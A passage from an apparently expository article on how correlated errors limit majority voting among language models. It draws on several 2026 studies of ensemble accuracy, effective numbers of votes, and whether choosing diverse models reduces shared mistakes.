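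Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for such similarities. A wrong answer is much more likely to win a vote when the mistaken models all choose it.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the vote's error was 15.7%, compared with an average of 25.4% for the models, and it did better than 11 of the 15.

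At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them. This is weak evidence because each question had four options, and at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

A vote can only return an answer that one of its members gave, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions on which at least one model is right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this ceiling for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics problems, the best model was right on 83.6%, and at least one model was right on 94.8%.

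Chen also shows how much the ceiling depends on the question format. When 79 GPQA questions were presented with answer options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, every model got the same ten of these questions wrong.

Actual votes fall far below the ceiling. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models and compared each group's vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, and 2 points less accurate on a mix of easier tests.

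Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found the same pattern. Votes among three models beat the best member in 9.95% of 4,060 groups on MMLU-Pro, and in 4.68% of 1,540 groups on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The best member was right and both others wrong about three times as often as it was wrong and both others right, so the majority overruled its correct answers more often than it corrected its wrong ones. These comparisons somewhat favour the best member because Kim chose it with hindsight. When Kim chose it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, the shares rose to 16.2% and 12.8%.

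For some of these votes, the published figures allow a comparison with the factor-two bound:

| Vote | Average error | Vote's error | Ratio (bound: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 64 samples, GPQA | 65.8% | 63.1% | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B, 64 samples, GPQA | 72.7% | 68.7% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1, 50 samples, GPQA | 52.6% | 52.0% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 50 samples with step-by-step reasoning, AIME | 62.5% | 55.8% | 0.89 |
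| 15 models, Colombian law | 25.4% | 15.7% | 0.62 |

The two GPT-4.1 rows are the extremes among the eight combinations of model, test and prompt in that data. Every vote did better than its average member, as the forests and image classifiers did. The poll has the lowest ratio, but its questions were much easier for the models, so the table doesn't show that polling is better than repeated sampling.

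### What correlated votes are worth

The effective number of votes is a common way to express how much correlation reduces the value of a vote. Let ρ be the correlation between two voters' mistakes, which is 0 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. If N equally weighted voters all have error rate a and every pair has correlation ρ, then

variance of W(x) = a(1 − a) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

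For uncorrelated voters, the variance would be a(1 − a)/N. The wrong weight of the N correlated voters therefore varies as much as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

uncorrelated voters. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight votes with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 8/3.1 = 2.6 votes. Adding more voters doesn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3 in this case. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, cite a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models acting as judges was worth only about two independent votes. By the formula above, that would mean a correlation of about 0.44.

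The formula also applies to repeated samples from one model, because differences in difficulty between questions make their mistakes correlated.

Two majority votes with the same effective number of voters can have very different error rates, because the formula matches only the variance. The voters from the previous section that err 49% of the time on 51% of inputs have a correlation of 0.32, so any number of them count as at most 3.1 independent voters, but a majority vote among enough of them almost never errs.

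To find the actual limit for a large vote, we need to assume more about how the mistakes are related. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, do this for yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely. In their model, each voter has a hidden score on each question:

score = √r · U + √(1 − r) · V

U is the same for all voters and represents how easy the question is, while V is separate for each voter. Both are standard normal variables, and r is the correlation between two voters' scores. A voter errs if its score is below the cut-off c = Φ⁻¹(a), where a is the voter's error rate and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

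On a question with a given U, the voters err independently, and each is more likely wrong than right exactly when √r · U is below c. As the number of voters grows, the vote's error therefore tends to the probability that U is below c/√r:

L(MV) → Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) / √r)

Turkmen and colleagues prove that with infinitely many models, no other way of combining the answers can have a lower error. Among 12 models answering medical questions, they estimated an average correlation r of 0.55. With that correlation and an error rate of 20% per model, even a vote of infinitely many models would err on 12.8% of questions. On film reviews, the average r was 0.90, so a vote of models with an error rate of 5% could not get below 4.1%.

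The hidden scores are more strongly correlated than the mistakes. At an error rate of 20%, r = 0.55 corresponds to ρ of about 0.33, or an effective number of three votes. Three independent voters would err on 10.4% of questions, somewhat below the true limit of 12.8%.

Even this limit may be too optimistic. Chen fitted the same kind of statistical model to the 67 language models' answers on the mathematics problems. It predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.1% of the problems, but the actual figure was 5.2%. That is only 17 problems, so the ratio of about 2.5 is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4. Turkmen and colleagues had found a good fit for their 12 language models. Pool size may explain some of the difference, since in Chen's data the gap between the predicted and actual rates grew steadily as the pool got larger.

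Chen attributes the excess to problems that all the models get wrong at once, which correlations between pairs of models cannot reveal. Faulty questions can have the same effect. Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian test required a document that the models had not received, and one had a self-contradictory answer option.

### Does choosing diverse models help?

Nitarach tested whether more varied voters would reduce the correlated mistakes that limit a vote, using repeated samples from one model, gpt-oss-120b, on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Eight samples with the same prompt solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Two samples with each of four different strategies solved 38, and two milder mixtures solved 40 each. The score with the standard prompt typically varied by 1.7 from run to run, so these single results don't show an effect in either direction. Switching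 to a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, lowered the average to 31.0.

A group of models can also look diverse because some of them are weak. Kim examined a diversity score that counts how often two models are not both right. Across groups of three models, the rank correlation between this score and the models' average error was about 0.99. Choosing the groups with the highest scores would therefore mostly select the least accurate models. A fair test of diversity has to compare models of similar accuracy.

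Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best model. The correlation between mistakes was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers, which makes the three votes equivalent to 1.6 and 1.2 independent votes, respectively. The vote among different models was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, its advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

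Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measure of diversity that needs no test questions. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compress together. Text compresses better when it repeats patterns, so a pair that compresses poorly has less structure in common. They corrected for length and character frequency.

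They then picked the 200 groups of five models that were most diverse by this measure and tested them on ten benchmarks. A group answered only if at least three models agreed. Per 100 questions, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right ones, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for groups of equal accuracy. About a third of the reduction in wrong answers came from leaving more questions unanswered. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning also reduced wrong answers, but by less.

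Gorbett and colleagues are more sceptical. They studied pairs of models drawn from 15 open-weight models, using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between the probes' mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

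The reason is that correlation accounts for only part of the joint error. For two voters with the same error rate a,

joint mistakes = a² + ρ · a(1 − a)

If two models each err on 20% of claims, lowering the correlation ρ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of claims that both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 17.5% without changing ρ would reduce it almost as much, to 8.3%. Slightly lower accuracy can therefore cancel the benefit of choosing a more diverse pair.

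The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The fall from 9.8% to 8.9% is a reduction of about a tenth, close to the reduction in wrong answers that Tieman and Markou found. But Tieman and Markou selected the most diverse groups from more than 500,000 possible ones and compared them with equally accurate groups, whereas a model's family only roughly predicts its mistakes.
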